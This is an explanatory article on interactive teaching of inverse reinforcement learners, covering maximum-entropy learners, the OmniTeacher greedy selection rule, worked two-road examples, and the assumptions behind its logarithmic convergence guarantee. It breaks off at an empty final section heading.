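# Interactive and iterative teaching of inverse reinforcement learners

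## The teacher, the learner and what passes between them

Interactive teaching of inverse reinforcement learners is a machine learning topic in which a teacher chooses demonstrations one at a time, and a learner tries to work out from them which outcomes are worth pursuing. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) introduce the problem with the example of a driving instructor who sees that her pupil cannot park in reverse, so she demonstrates reverse parking and makes it the next exercise. They had tutoring systems for drivers and surgeons in mind, but in their mathematics both the teacher and the learner are programs. The teacher must decide, given what the learner does now, which demonstration to show next so that the whole course takes as few demonstrations as possible.

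### The task and its reward

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over start states, a numerical reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from a start state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes.

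Most of the theory assumes that the reward depends on a short list of reward features, which are numbers describing what matters about a state or an action, such as whether the car is on grass or has hit a pedestrian. In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the weights determine what is good and bad. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted sums of the features along a trajectory, averaged over the policy's possible trajectories. The policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward, whatever the weights are, and much of the discussion below relies on this fact.

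In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), quoted in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to determine which reward function the actor is optimising. The learner then acts on the reward it has inferred. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that IRL is appealing because people walk and drive with ease but would find it hard to write down a reward function for either.

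Behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward, however. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so optimal behaviour cannot reveal the reward's scale, though this is harmless for an agent that always acts optimally. Gleave and Toyer describe a worse ambiguity, in which two reward functions match on everything in the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited. A teacher that picks the start states can reduce this ambiguity by placing demonstrations where the learner's estimate is still wrong.

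Machine teaching is the study of how to choose data for a learner. The learner's algorithm is fixed and the teacher already knows the target, so the teacher can vary only the data. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) distinguishes this from machine learning, which optimises a model rather than data. The teacher needs data because some learners can't receive the target directly. A trainee surgeon, for example, learns from examples and can't be given a vector of weights. The *Overview* compares the target to a message and the learning algorithm to a decoder that the sender cannot change. The same mathematics applies to an attacker who poisons training data to teach the learner a target of the attacker's choosing.

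### The protocol

In each round of teaching, the teacher observes the learner's current policy, or an estimate of it, then picks a start state and shows a demonstration from there. The learner updates its estimate of the reward and computes a new policy from that estimate.

The teacher can only use start states in which the environment can really begin, and it has to produce the demonstration by following its own policy. It cannot make up a trajectory just because the learner would find it instructive. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues let the teacher pick the trajectory that best suits its purpose when several can follow from the same start state.

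The teacher and the learner both know the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but only the teacher knows the reward. In a driving task, for example, the learner already knows what turning the wheel does to the car and has to learn that hitting a pedestrian is worse than driving on grass. The formal results rely on this assumption, which is reasonable for a computer program with a simulator but a strong simplification for a human pupil, who has to learn how to handle the car and what to avoid at the same time.

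What the teacher knows about the learner differs from one study to the next, and the field has names for the main cases.

- Batch teaching means fixing the whole set of demonstrations before teaching starts, without feedback from the learner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends this line of work from a single environment to several, and from demonstrations to other kinds of feedback such as comparisons.
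- Interactive teaching means choosing each demonstration after observing the learner's current weights or behaviour.
- An omniscient teacher is an interactive teacher that knows the learner's weights, features, step sizes and update rule, the update rule being the way in which the learner changes its weights after a demonstration. It can work out in advance where each demonstration would take the learner, and choose accordingly.
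- A blackbox teacher does not know the update rule, and only estimates the learner's policy from its behaviour.

Papers differ in how much of the learner's behaviour the teacher can observe. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, assume for simplicity that the teacher sees the learner's whole policy in every round. They add that in practice the teacher could estimate the policy by probing, which means asking the learner to act from given start states. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, let the teacher see only one trajectory per round, arguing that a real learner will not complete many test runs from every possible start state.

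The learner does not request anything in any of these cases. A separate literature, on active IRL, studies learners that request the demonstrations they would find most useful. Here the teacher takes the initiative, knowing what the learner is trying to learn but having to guess the learner's current state, which an active learner would know.

### The value gap

A teacher's success depends on what the learner ends up doing. Write V(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π under the true reward, averaged over the environment's start states. With π_E for the teacher's policy and π_L for the learner's, the value gap is

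|V(π_E) − V(π_L)|.

Zayanov and colleagues use the same difference without the absolute value and call it the expected value difference. Teaching succeeds once the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε chosen beforehand, and a better teacher gets there with fewer demonstrations.

The value gap measures behaviour, so errors in the learner's weights don't affect it unless they change how the learner acts. For a linear reward with true weights w, the gap is the absolute value of the dot product of w and the difference between the teacher's and the learner's feature expectations. It is at most the length of w times the distance between the two feature expectations. A learner that drives over as much grass and hits as few pedestrians as the teacher has a gap of zero, even if its weights are very different from the true ones.

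Kamalaruban and colleagues also mention a stricter test, the total variation distance, which compares how often teacher and learner visit each state and take each action there. Two drivers can earn the same reward on different routes, and this test would distinguish them. But their main theorem bounds the value gap, and Yengera and colleagues define success by the value gap alone.

Counting only demonstrations ignores the teacher's computing time and the time spent observing the learner. That is reasonable when the learner is a program. But if the learner is a person, a method that requires forty test drives before every lesson would still count as using one demonstration per lesson, so comparing methods by demonstrations alone would make it look more efficient than it is.

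### The maximum-entropy learner

Since many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, an IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Most of this work teaches a learner that uses the maximum causal entropy principle, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced between 2008 and 2013. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the principle as selecting the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those whose feature statistics match the expert's. Entropy measures how random the choice of actions is, and "causal" means that each action may depend on the past but not on later states. The learner therefore matches the demonstrations and assumes as little as possible beyond them. Gleave and Toyer also justify the principle using game theory. If an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those consistent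 with the data, the maximum-entropy choice would minimize the expected log loss.

A reward function comes out of this almost as a by-product. The requirement that features match brings one multiplier per feature into the optimisation, a sort of price for violating the match, and these multipliers behave exactly like reward weights. They are the learner's weights, λ. The policy that goes with them is the soft Bellman policy, which three equations define:

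π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Here R is the learner's current reward estimate and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In these equations V is the learner's own soft value of a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In ordinary planning V(s) would be the largest Q(s, a), and the logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. The top equation turns the values into probabilities, so that an action whose Q-value is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and no action has probability zero. Soft value iteration solves the equations by applying the lower two repeatedly until the values settle.

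With this softness, the learner can make sense of imperfect demonstrations because it treats a bad action as a random slip. Gleave and Toyer count this as a main reason to use the model for human behaviour. Softness also makes the scale of the weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the best action but makes the learner choose it more often.

The target weights λ* therefore need not be the weights of the true reward. In the set-up of Kamalaruban and colleagues, the teacher acts optimally, but a learner with the true weights would still sometimes stray onto the grass, and the gap could stay above the tolerance. So they define λ* as a set of weights whose soft policy earns nearly as much as the teacher's. When the reward is linear, they compute λ* by fitting the learner's model to a large sample of the teacher's demonstrations.

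### One step per demonstration

After a demonstration ξ_t from start state s_t, the learner changes its weights as follows:

λ_{t+1} = Π[ λ_t + η_t · ( μ(ξ_t) − μ(π_t, s_t) ) ]

The first μ is the discounted total of the features in the demonstration. The second is the total that the learner expects to meet if it starts in the same state and follows its current policy π_t. The step size η_t sets how far the difference moves the weights. Π is a projection: if the step would carry the weights outside a ball of some large radius z around the origin, the learner takes the nearest point of the ball instead. It then runs soft value iteration again and has a new policy. (Kamalaruban and colleagues include a factor of 1 − γ in the feature totals and Yengera and colleagues do not, a difference that the step size can absorb.)

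The learner lowers its weight on grass if the demonstration contains less grass than the learner would have driven over, and leaves the weight unchanged if the amounts match. A demonstration of something the learner already does therefore teaches it nothing, which is why the teacher observes the learner.

The rule can be justified by maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the weights that make the teacher's actions as probable as possible under the learner's policy. This is equivalent to minimising the expected value of −Σ γ^τ log π(a_τ | s_τ) over the teacher's demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer work out the gradient. By the top equation above, log π is Q minus V. Expanding Q into the immediate reward and the value of the next state, then summing along the demonstration, cancels the values of successive states in pairs and leaves the demonstration's total reward minus the soft value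 of the start state. The derivative of the total reward with respect to the weights is the demonstration's feature total, and the derivative of the start state's value is the feature total that the learner expects from there. The direction of steepest improvement is therefore the teacher's feature expectations minus the learner's.

The sequential learner's update is one noisy step of maximum likelihood, because the learner uses one demonstration from one start state in place of the teacher's feature expectations, which it does not have. If start states were drawn at random from the environment and trajectories from the teacher's policy, the steps would point in the right direction on average, but any single step could be far off.

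The cancellation is exact for a single demonstration only when transitions are deterministic, because Q contains an average over next states and a trajectory contains only the ones that occurred. The conference text of *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the step the gradient of the loss on the demonstration shown. In the longer version, which contains the derivation, Kamalaruban and colleagues call it an "empirical counterpart" of the gradient of the expected loss. The longer version's wording is safer, since it also holds when the environment is random.

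Ordinary IRL repeats its update step on a fixed collection of demonstrations until the weights settle, so the order of the demonstrations makes no difference. The learner of Kamalaruban and colleagues takes a single step per demonstration and moves on. Zayanov and colleagues stress this when they contrast it with their own estimation routine, which takes many steps on each trajectory. A teacher can therefore influence this learner through the order and timing of demonstrations, because the same demonstration can move it a long way in the first round and hardly at all in the thirtieth.

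The learner also doesn't account for the teacher's choice of demonstrations. Its update makes sense for a random sample of the teacher's behaviour, but the teacher gives it a selected one. The method depends on this mismatch, because the teacher speeds up learning by choosing a biased sample that the learner treats as unbiased.

The update also applies to rewards that are not weighted sums, such as polynomials or neural networks, with the derivative of the reward with respect to the weights replacing the features. Kamalaruban and colleagues caution that for such rewards the soft Bellman policy may no longer be the solution to any maximum-entropy problem, so using it becomes a modelling assumption.

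### Two roads

A toy numerical example illustrates the update. Every episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect, and there are two equally likely start states. The driver chooses between grass and a clear road from start A, and between a pedestrian and a clear road from start B. Grass has features (1, 0), a pedestrian (0, 1) and a clear road (0, 0). The step size is 1 and the ball is too large to affect the update. For simplicity, the target weights and the true reward weights are both (−1, −2), so grass gives a reward of −1 and a pedestrian −2.

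As Yengera and colleagues assume in their analysis, the teacher follows the soft policy of the target weights. It takes the clear road 73% of the time from A and 88% from B. It drives imperfectly, but it can provide a clear-road demonstration from either start.

The learner starts at (0, 0), where it is indifferent between the options and takes each half the time, so from A it expects features of (0.5, 0). The clear road from A has features (0, 0), and the difference moves the learner to (−0.5, 0). By the same calculation, the clear road from B moves it from (0, 0) to (0, −0.5).

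| Demonstration | Features shown | Features expected | New weights | Value gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Clear road from A | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.44 |
| Clear road from B | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | 0.37 |

Each demonstration affects one weight. After the lesson at A, the learner drives onto the grass 38% of the time instead of 50%, but it still hits the pedestrian at B half the time. The lesson at B changes the learner's behaviour by the same amount, but each mistake avoided there is worth twice as much, so the value gap falls about twice as far. A teacher that drew its start states at random would still give half its lessons at A.

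The example also shows the noise in updates from single demonstrations. The exact likelihood gradient at A depends on the difference between the teacher's 27% chance of grass and the learner's 50%, and would move the grass weight by −0.23. The clear-road demonstration moves it by −0.5. A demonstration in which this teacher happens to drive on the grass would move it by +0.5, in the wrong direction. The teacher's policy produces the two demonstrations in the proportions 73 to 27, so the average update is again −0.23.

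Repeating the lesson at A has a smaller effect each time and eventually overshoots the target. A second clear road moves the grass weight from −0.50 to −0.88, and a third moves it to −1.17, past the target of −1. Even at exactly −1, the learner expects some grass because its policy is soft, so another clear road would lower the weight by a further 0.27. Under random demonstrations, the occasional route over grass would raise the weight again and balance this effect. A teacher that shows only clear roads provides no such correction, so it has to know when to stop. A learner that overshoots both targets drives better than this teacher, but the value gap is an absolute difference, so the improvement counts as an error.

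### A learner without a reward

Some of the experiments instead use a behavioural-cloning learner, which has no reward function and fits the teacher's actions directly, much as a classifier fits labels. In Yengera and colleagues' version, CrossEnt-BC, every action in every state has a score, in the simplest case a weighted sum of features, and the learner picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. To update, the learner compares the features of the teacher's action at each state in the demonstration with the average features of the actions it would have taken there, and moves its weights by the summed difference.

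On the two roads, the behavioural-cloning learner is indistinguishable from the maximum-entropy learner. Nothing follows the single action, so an action's score equals its soft value, and the clear road takes the weights to (−0.5, 0) or (0, −0.5) as before. In longer episodes, the maximum-entropy learner plans ahead with its reward estimate, and the features it expects include those of places it would reach only by its own mistakes, whereas the behavioural-cloning learner makes its comparison only at states on the teacher's route. For the harder navigation tasks in their experiments, Yengera and colleagues compute the scores with a six-layer neural network instead of the weighted sum.

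## A teacher that knows how the learner updates

The omniscient teacher's method of choosing demonstrations comes from research on simpler learners. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied programs that learn regression and classification from labelled examples. Most earlier work on machine teaching looked for the smallest training set that leads to the target. Liu and colleagues instead studied a learner that adjusts its weights slightly after each example, and let the teacher see those weights before choosing the next example.

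The learner makes predictions from a weighted sum of inputs. After each example, it moves its weights slightly in the direction that most reduces its error on that example, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The omniscient teacher picks the example that will bring the learner's next weights closest to the target weights.

If the teacher can construct any input up to a fixed length, it can choose one that points along the line between the learner's weights and the target. For several common error measures, each example then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of examples needed to get within ε of the target grows only as log(1/ε). If the fraction were one fifth, 21 examples would cut the distance to about a hundredth of what it was, and another 21 would cut it to about a ten-thousandth. Liu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic rate for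 a teacher with a pool of ready-made examples, but only if the teacher can rescale them and the pool covers enough directions.

Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments used a pool without rescaling, which these theorems don't cover. Learners still progressed faster with the omniscient teacher than with random examples, on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits. The researchers also trained learners on only the examples the teacher had selected, but in random order. These learners were slower than the ones that received the teacher's sequence, so the order of the examples helped as well as their selection.

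*Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, applied the method to IRL, and the 2019 conference paper developed it into an algorithm called OmniTeacher. The method transfers naturally because the maximum-entropy learner also takes one gradient-like step per round. In the workshop paper, Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that random demonstrations take on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the learner's expected loss within ε of its minimum. Their own teacher takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds to bring the learner's weights within ε of the target, given suitable demonstrations. The two results bound different quantities, so comparing them does not directly measure the speed-up.

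### The selection rule

OmniTeacher replaces the teacher's target policy with target weights λ*, because the learner's updates act on weights. It then greedily chooses the demonstration that leaves the learner's weights closest to λ* after the next update, without planning further ahead.

The rule follows from the learner's update in one line of algebra. For a demonstration ξ from start state s, write d for the features shown minus the features expected, μ(ξ) − μ(π_t, s). The learner moves from λ_t to λ_t + η_t · d, and the squared distance to the target becomes

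‖λ_{t+1} − λ*‖² = ‖λ_t − λ*‖² + η_t² · ‖d‖² − 2η_t · ⟨λ* − λ_t, d⟩

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The teacher can't change the first term on the right, since it is the distance before the lesson. It therefore picks the start state and demonstration that make the other two terms together as small as possible. (This leaves out the projection onto the ball of radius z. The omission is harmless, because the target lies inside the ball and projecting onto a ball never takes a point further from anything inside it.)

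The second term, the squared length of the step, is large when the demonstration differs greatly from what the learner would have done. The third term measures how far the step goes in the direction of the target. Liu and colleagues call the corresponding quantities in their setting the "difficulty" and "usefulness" of an example, and say their teacher prefers easy but useful examples.

The two terms also determine when a lesson does harm. If the step makes an angle θ with the direction to the target, it brings the learner closer only if it is shorter than 2 cos θ times the remaining distance. The best length is half that limit. A learner far from the target can therefore benefit from a long step in roughly the right direction, but the same step would carry a nearby learner past the target.

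To apply the rule, the teacher needs the learner's expected features from every start state. It knows the learner's weights and the environment, so it can run soft value iteration and compute these features from the resulting policy. It then compares the available demonstrations one by one.

### The rule on the two roads

In the two-road example, the learner starts at (0, 0) and the target is (−1, −2), a distance of 2.24. A clear road from A moves the learner to (−0.5, 0), and one from B moves it to (0, −0.5). The steps are equally long, so the second term is 0.25 in both cases. But the target is twice as far in the pedestrian direction, so the third term is −1 for A and −2 for B. The distance falls to 2.06 with A and 1.80 with B, so the teacher picks B.

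| Round | Distance after a lesson at A | Distance after a lesson at B | Choice | Value gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 1.80 | B | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.50 | B | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.30 | A | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.97 | B | 0.17 |

In the second round, a lesson at B moves the learner by only 0.38, because the learner already avoids the pedestrian more than half the time. A lesson at A would still move it by 0.5, but the teacher chooses B again because the pedestrian weight is further from its target. By the third round, the step at B has shrunk to 0.29, and A becomes the better choice.

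If the teacher continues like this, it gives eight of the first ten lessons at B. The learner is then at (−0.88, −2.05), 0.13 from the target, and the value gap is below 0.01. After that, every available demonstration would move the learner further away. The rule still selects one because it only compares demonstrations with each other, so a practical teacher has to stop then, or the learner has to take smaller steps.

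### Demonstrations the teacher can give

For any start state, the teacher can work out what an ideal demonstration would look like. It sets the next weights equal to λ* in the update and solves for the features:

μ_ideal = μ(π_t, s) + (λ* − λ_t) / η_t

A single demonstration with these features would complete the teaching. But in the first round on the two roads, the ideal demonstration from A has features (−0.5, −2), or minus half a stretch of grass and minus two pedestrians. No drive has negative features, so even a teacher that could make up trajectories could not show this one. A smaller step size would make the ideal features even more extreme, because they would still have to produce the same change in weights.

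In the workshop paper, the teacher first works out an ideal "synthetic" demonstration, then chooses the feasible one with the nearest features. With the ideal given above, this leads to the same choice as the greedy rule, because the distance left after a lesson is the step size times the distance between the features shown and the ideal ones. In the two-road example, the clear road is 2.06 from the ideal for A and 1.80 from the ideal for B, as in the first row of the table.

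Real demonstrations must come from the teacher's own policy. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, only one trajectory can follow from each start state, so the teacher chooses a demonstration by choosing a start state. If either is random, the teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues searches over start states and trajectories together. The workshop paper suggests generating the chosen trajectory in a simulator or taking it from a stored pool.

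When the teacher chooses among random outcomes, the learner can mistake a chance event for the teacher's preference. Suppose pedestrians step into the road at random and the teacher picks a drive on which none appeared. The learner compares this drive with the number of pedestrians it expects to meet on average, and lowers its weight on pedestrians as if the teacher had avoided them on purpose. The teacher may still want this update.

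A limited choice of demonstrations can also keep the learner from reaching the target. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023), which covers learners that fit a whole function instead of a fixed list of weights, warns that a teacher with a limited pool of examples may lead the learner to a worse target if the best examples lie outside the pool. An IRL teacher faces the same risk if its own driving leaves out something the learner needs to see.

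### Where the target weights come from

In the two-road example, the teacher has so far followed the soft policy of the true reward weights, so the true weights were the right target. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' set-up, the teacher acts optimally, so on the two roads it would never touch the grass or hit a pedestrian. A learner that reached the true weights of (−1, −2) would still choose the grass 27% of the time and the pedestrian 12% of the time. Even if the teacher steered the learner perfectly to those weights, a third of the value gap would remain (0.25, compared with 0.75 before teaching).

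For a linear reward, the target is instead the set of weights that best fits the teacher's behaviour. The gradient of the likelihood is zero at its maximum, so a learner with these weights has the same feature expectations as the teacher and would earn the same reward, even though the weights need not resemble the true ones.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also bound the number of demonstrations that the teacher needs for this fit. Let d now stand for the number of features, ε for the tolerance on the value gap and w for the true reward weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights leave a gap of at most ε/2 if the number m of demonstrations satisfies

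m ≥ (2d / α²) · log(2d / δ), with α = (1 − γ) · ε / (2‖w‖)

and each demonstration runs for log_γ(α / (2√d)) steps. The other half of the tolerance allows for the learner not quite reaching the target.

For the driving simulator, which has eight features and a true weight vector of length 12.5, the formula gives about 5.8 million demonstrations. This assumes a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 (the penalty for two cells of grass) and a 5% chance of failure. The learner never sees these demonstrations, so they do not count towards the number used to teach it. The teacher knows the environment and its own policy, so in a small task it could calculate its feature expectations exactly instead of sampling.

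The fit has a more serious problem. Kamalaruban and colleagues credit Ziebart (2010) with a proof that the likelihood problem has a unique solution, whose policy earns exactly as much as the teacher's. This cannot be true of an optimal teacher in any task where mistakes are possible. In the model that Gleave and Toyer set out, a soft policy with finite weights gives every action a positive probability, so it sometimes makes mistakes and earns less than an optimal policy on average.

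In the two-road example, the optimal teacher always takes the clear road from A. The learner gives this action a probability of 73% at a grass weight of −1, 88% at −2 and more than 99% at −5. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight falls, so no finite weight maximises it. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same limit, in which the policy approaches a deterministic one only as the importance of entropy relative to reward goes to zero. This is equivalent to letting the reward weights grow without bound in magnitude.

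The convergence theorem requires only finite weights whose policy comes within ε/2 of the teacher's reward, rather than an exact match. Such weights exist when the learner's features can express the true reward. For example, the true weights can be multiplied by a large number k. The soft policy maximises reward plus discounted entropy, and with n actions the total discounted entropy is at most log n / (1 − γ). Multiplying the weights scales the reward by k but leaves this limit unchanged, so the learner loses at most log n / (k(1 − γ)) of true reward to randomness. Setting k = 2 log n / (ε(1 − γ)) therefore keeps the loss within ε/2.

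On the two roads, multiplying the true weights by 2.4 is enough for a tolerance of 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.01 takes a factor of 4.65. The learner also moves more slowly as it approaches the more distant target. At a grass weight of −4.65 it expects less than 0.01 of grass, so another clear road changes the weight by less than 0.01. With a step size of 1, the learner would need more than a hundred lessons at A to get that far. The claim that suitable target weights exist still holds, but a teacher that fits them to perfect behaviour has to decide where to stop, and a needlessly distant target would add lessons.

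### The case against choosing one step at a time

A greedy teacher, which picks the best demonstration for the next round, may not choose the best sequence overall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their teachers are "not necessarily optimal". Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, measured how much worse the greedy rule can be than the optimal sequence. They treated teaching as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system to a goal in the least time. The learner's weights are the state of the system, and the examples are the controls.

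Lessard and colleagues tested a learner that fits a linear relationship by gradient descent on squared error, with a step size of 0.01 and with inputs and labels of size at most 1. To find the shortest teaching sequence, they used a numerical solver to check whether any sequence of a given length could reach the target exactly, then narrowed down the smallest length that worked. In three tasks the greedy teacher needed 219, 241 and 310 examples, while the solver found sequences of 151, 153 and 259. In a second set of tasks, they kept the shape of the problem and doubled its scale each time. They also included a teacher that always moves the learner in a straight line towards the target.

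| Task | Greedy | Straight line | Shortest sequence found | Greedy length divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 1) to (2, 0) | 233 | 161 | 148 | 1.6 |
| From (0, 2) to (4, 0) | 721 | 330 | 221 | 3.3 |
| From (0, 4) to (8, 0) | 2,667 | 867 | 292 | 9.1 |
| From (0, 8) to (16, 0) | 10,581 | 2,849 | 346 | 30.6 |

In the last row, the greedy course is about 31 times as long as the shortest one. Lessard and colleagues say that this ratio grows exponentially with scale, but their four rows show slower growth, with the ratio rising by a factor of between 2 and 3.4 each time the scale doubles.

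This happens because the learner can move much further in some directions than in others, depending on its current weights. The greedy teacher makes fast progress at first but leads the learner to a region where it can take only small steps towards the target. The optimal teacher's path looks like a detour but keeps the steps long. The straight-line teacher may make less progress than the greedy one in a single round, but it also beats it in all four rows because its path avoids the slow region for longer.

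These numbers do not carry over to IRL, because the maximum-entropy learner has a different update. On the two roads, each lesson changes only one weight, and each repetition reduces the squared distance by less than the one before. The greedy teacher, which takes the largest reduction first, therefore gets the best possible result for any number of clear-road lessons up to ten.

The greedy rule fails if the example is changed slightly. Suppose there are three equally likely starts, A, B and C, and the learner's alternative to the clear road is two stretches of grass from A, two pedestrians from B, and one of each from C. Let the target and true weights be (−1, −1), with a step size of 1 as before. A lesson at A moves the learner from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), which is still a distance of 1 from the target. A lesson at C moves it to (−0.5, −0.5), at a distance of 0.71. The greedy teacher picks C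 twice, which leaves the learner 0.33 from the target. If the teacher shows A and then B, the learner reaches the target exactly.

Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules out this kind of trap. It requires that if one set of weights is closer to the target than another, it is still at least as close after each has received its best possible next lesson. They use the condition to show that the omniscient teacher never converges more slowly than a random one. The condition also implies that if a greedy teacher's learner is at least as close to the target as a rival's before a round, it will be at least as close afterwards, whatever the rival shows. By induction, the greedy sequence of lessons is at least as good as any other, including the optimal one.

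The condition must therefore fail in the tasks of Lessard and colleagues, where better sequences exist. Liu and colleagues prove that squared error satisfies the condition when the teacher can use any input up to a fixed length, but their proposition doesn't limit the labels, as Lessard and colleagues do. The condition also fails in the example with three starts. The learner at (−0.5, −0.5) is closer to the target, but only the learner at (−1, 0) can reach it in one more lesson.

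The main argument for the greedy rule is that it needs little computation. A teacher choosing among eight possible demonstrations in each of twenty rounds has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences, while the greedy rule makes only eight comparisons per round. Lessard and colleagues' solver took about five minutes to find one sequence of 2,570 examples for a learner with two weights. A faster method, which treats time as continuous, took about two seconds on the same task, but its answer is hard to convert into a list of separate examples. The calculation would be harder for an IRL teacher, since every step of every sequence changes the learner's policy and requires another run of soft value iteration.

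The greedy rule also has the advantage of using feedback. In every round, a greedy teacher looks at the learner's actual weights and uses them to choose the next example. The optimal methods of Lessard and colleagues produce a fixed sequence in advance, and the researchers warn that small numerical errors build up until the learner's weights no longer match the plan. They suggest combining the two approaches by planning a good path first and then choosing examples that keep the learner close to it.

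Later researchers have continued to use greedy selection. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) presents it as the simplest way to approximate a problem over many rounds, though it takes a lot of computation when the teacher has to construct each example as a large image. *Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* (2023) reports that a greedy teacher beat random selection in theory and in experiments, even without knowing the learner's step size or error measure. But beating random selection is much easier than matching the shortest sequence. In the example with three starts, the greedy teacher's first two lessons reduce the value gap from 0.76 to 0.12, while two better-chosen lessons would have removed it.

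## What the convergence guarantee assumes and proves

The main theorem of Kamalaruban and colleagues covers the omniscient teacher and the maximum-entropy learner. It shows that the greedy rule reduces the value gap to any chosen tolerance ε in O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. For this to hold, the teacher must have suitable target weights, the learner's reward function must be able to express behaviour nearly as good as the teacher's, and every round must offer a demonstration that moves the learner almost straight towards the target, a condition the paper calls richness. Yengera and colleagues later proved the same rate for a teacher that doesn't know the update rule, again assuming richness. Zayanov and colleagues leave open the convergence of their own teacher, which sees one trajectory per round.

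A rate describes how the number of demonstrations grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. In the table below, the error starts at 1. The second column shows the number of rounds needed by a method that removes a tenth of the remaining error each round, and the other two show growth in proportion to 1/ε and 1/ε².

| Tolerance ε | A tenth of the error removed per round | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 10 | 100 |
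| 0.01 | 44 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 88 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

For each extra decimal place, the first method needs another 22 rounds, while the other counts grow by a factor of ten or a hundred. But a method with a logarithmic rate can still need more rounds at coarse tolerances, as it does in the first row, and its count depends heavily on the fraction of the error it removes per round. A method that removes only a hundredth of the error each time needs 459 rounds to reach 0.01.

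### The proof in three steps

The first step concerns the weights. Richness means that in every round the teacher can give a demonstration for which

μ(ξ_t) − μ(π_t, s_t) = β_t · (λ* − λ_t) + δ_t

The left side is the features shown minus the features expected, which determines the learner's step. The number β_t lies between 0 and 1/η_t and measures the part of the step that points at the target. The vector δ_t is the rest, and its length must not exceed a limit Δ_max. Substituting this into the update (and again leaving out the projection) gives

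λ_{t+1} − λ* = (1 − η_t β_t) · (λ_t − λ*) + η_t δ_t

The remaining distance therefore shrinks by the fraction η_t β_t, and the round adds an error of at most η_t · Δ_max. Let β be the smallest of these fractions over the whole course. Later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones along with everything else, so the total error stays bounded. Kamalaruban and colleagues choose Δ_max so that it takes up at most half of a permitted distance ε′. The initial distance shrinks to the other half after

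T = log( 2‖λ_1 − λ*‖ / ε′ ) / log( 1 / (1 − β) )

rounds. This is their Lemma 1. It applies to the greedy teacher because, if any available demonstration meets the condition, the greedy choice leaves the learner at least as close to the target as that one would.

The second step goes from weights to behaviour. Lemma 2 limits how much the expected true reward can differ between two soft policies with weights λ and λ′:

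|V(π_λ) − V(π_λ′)| ≤ R_max · √( 8m · ‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)⁵ )

R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The number m is an upper bound on how fast the learner's reward estimate changes with its weights. If the estimate is a weighted sum of d features between 0 and 1, m can be set to √d.

The fifth power comes from three factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the proof. First, a change in the weights alters the estimated reward of every step, and these changes add up over the future, which multiplies the effect on the learner's soft values by up to 1/(1 − γ). Second, the altered values slightly change the action probabilities in each state, and these differences also add up, because a driver who turns off the road once will be in different places afterwards. The third factor appears when the proof converts differences in where the learner goes into differences in total reward. The last two factors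 are outside the square root, so each is squared when moved inside it.

In the third step, the tolerance splits into two halves. Lemma 2 allows the learner to lose ε/2 by stopping short of the target weights, which fixes the permitted distance at

ε′ = (1 − γ)⁵ · ε² / (32 · m · R_max²)

The other ε/2 covers the difference between the teacher's policy and the soft policy of the target weights. Kamalaruban and colleagues call the learner ε/2-learnable if some weights inside its ball come within ε/2 of the teacher's reward.

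### Numbers for the bound

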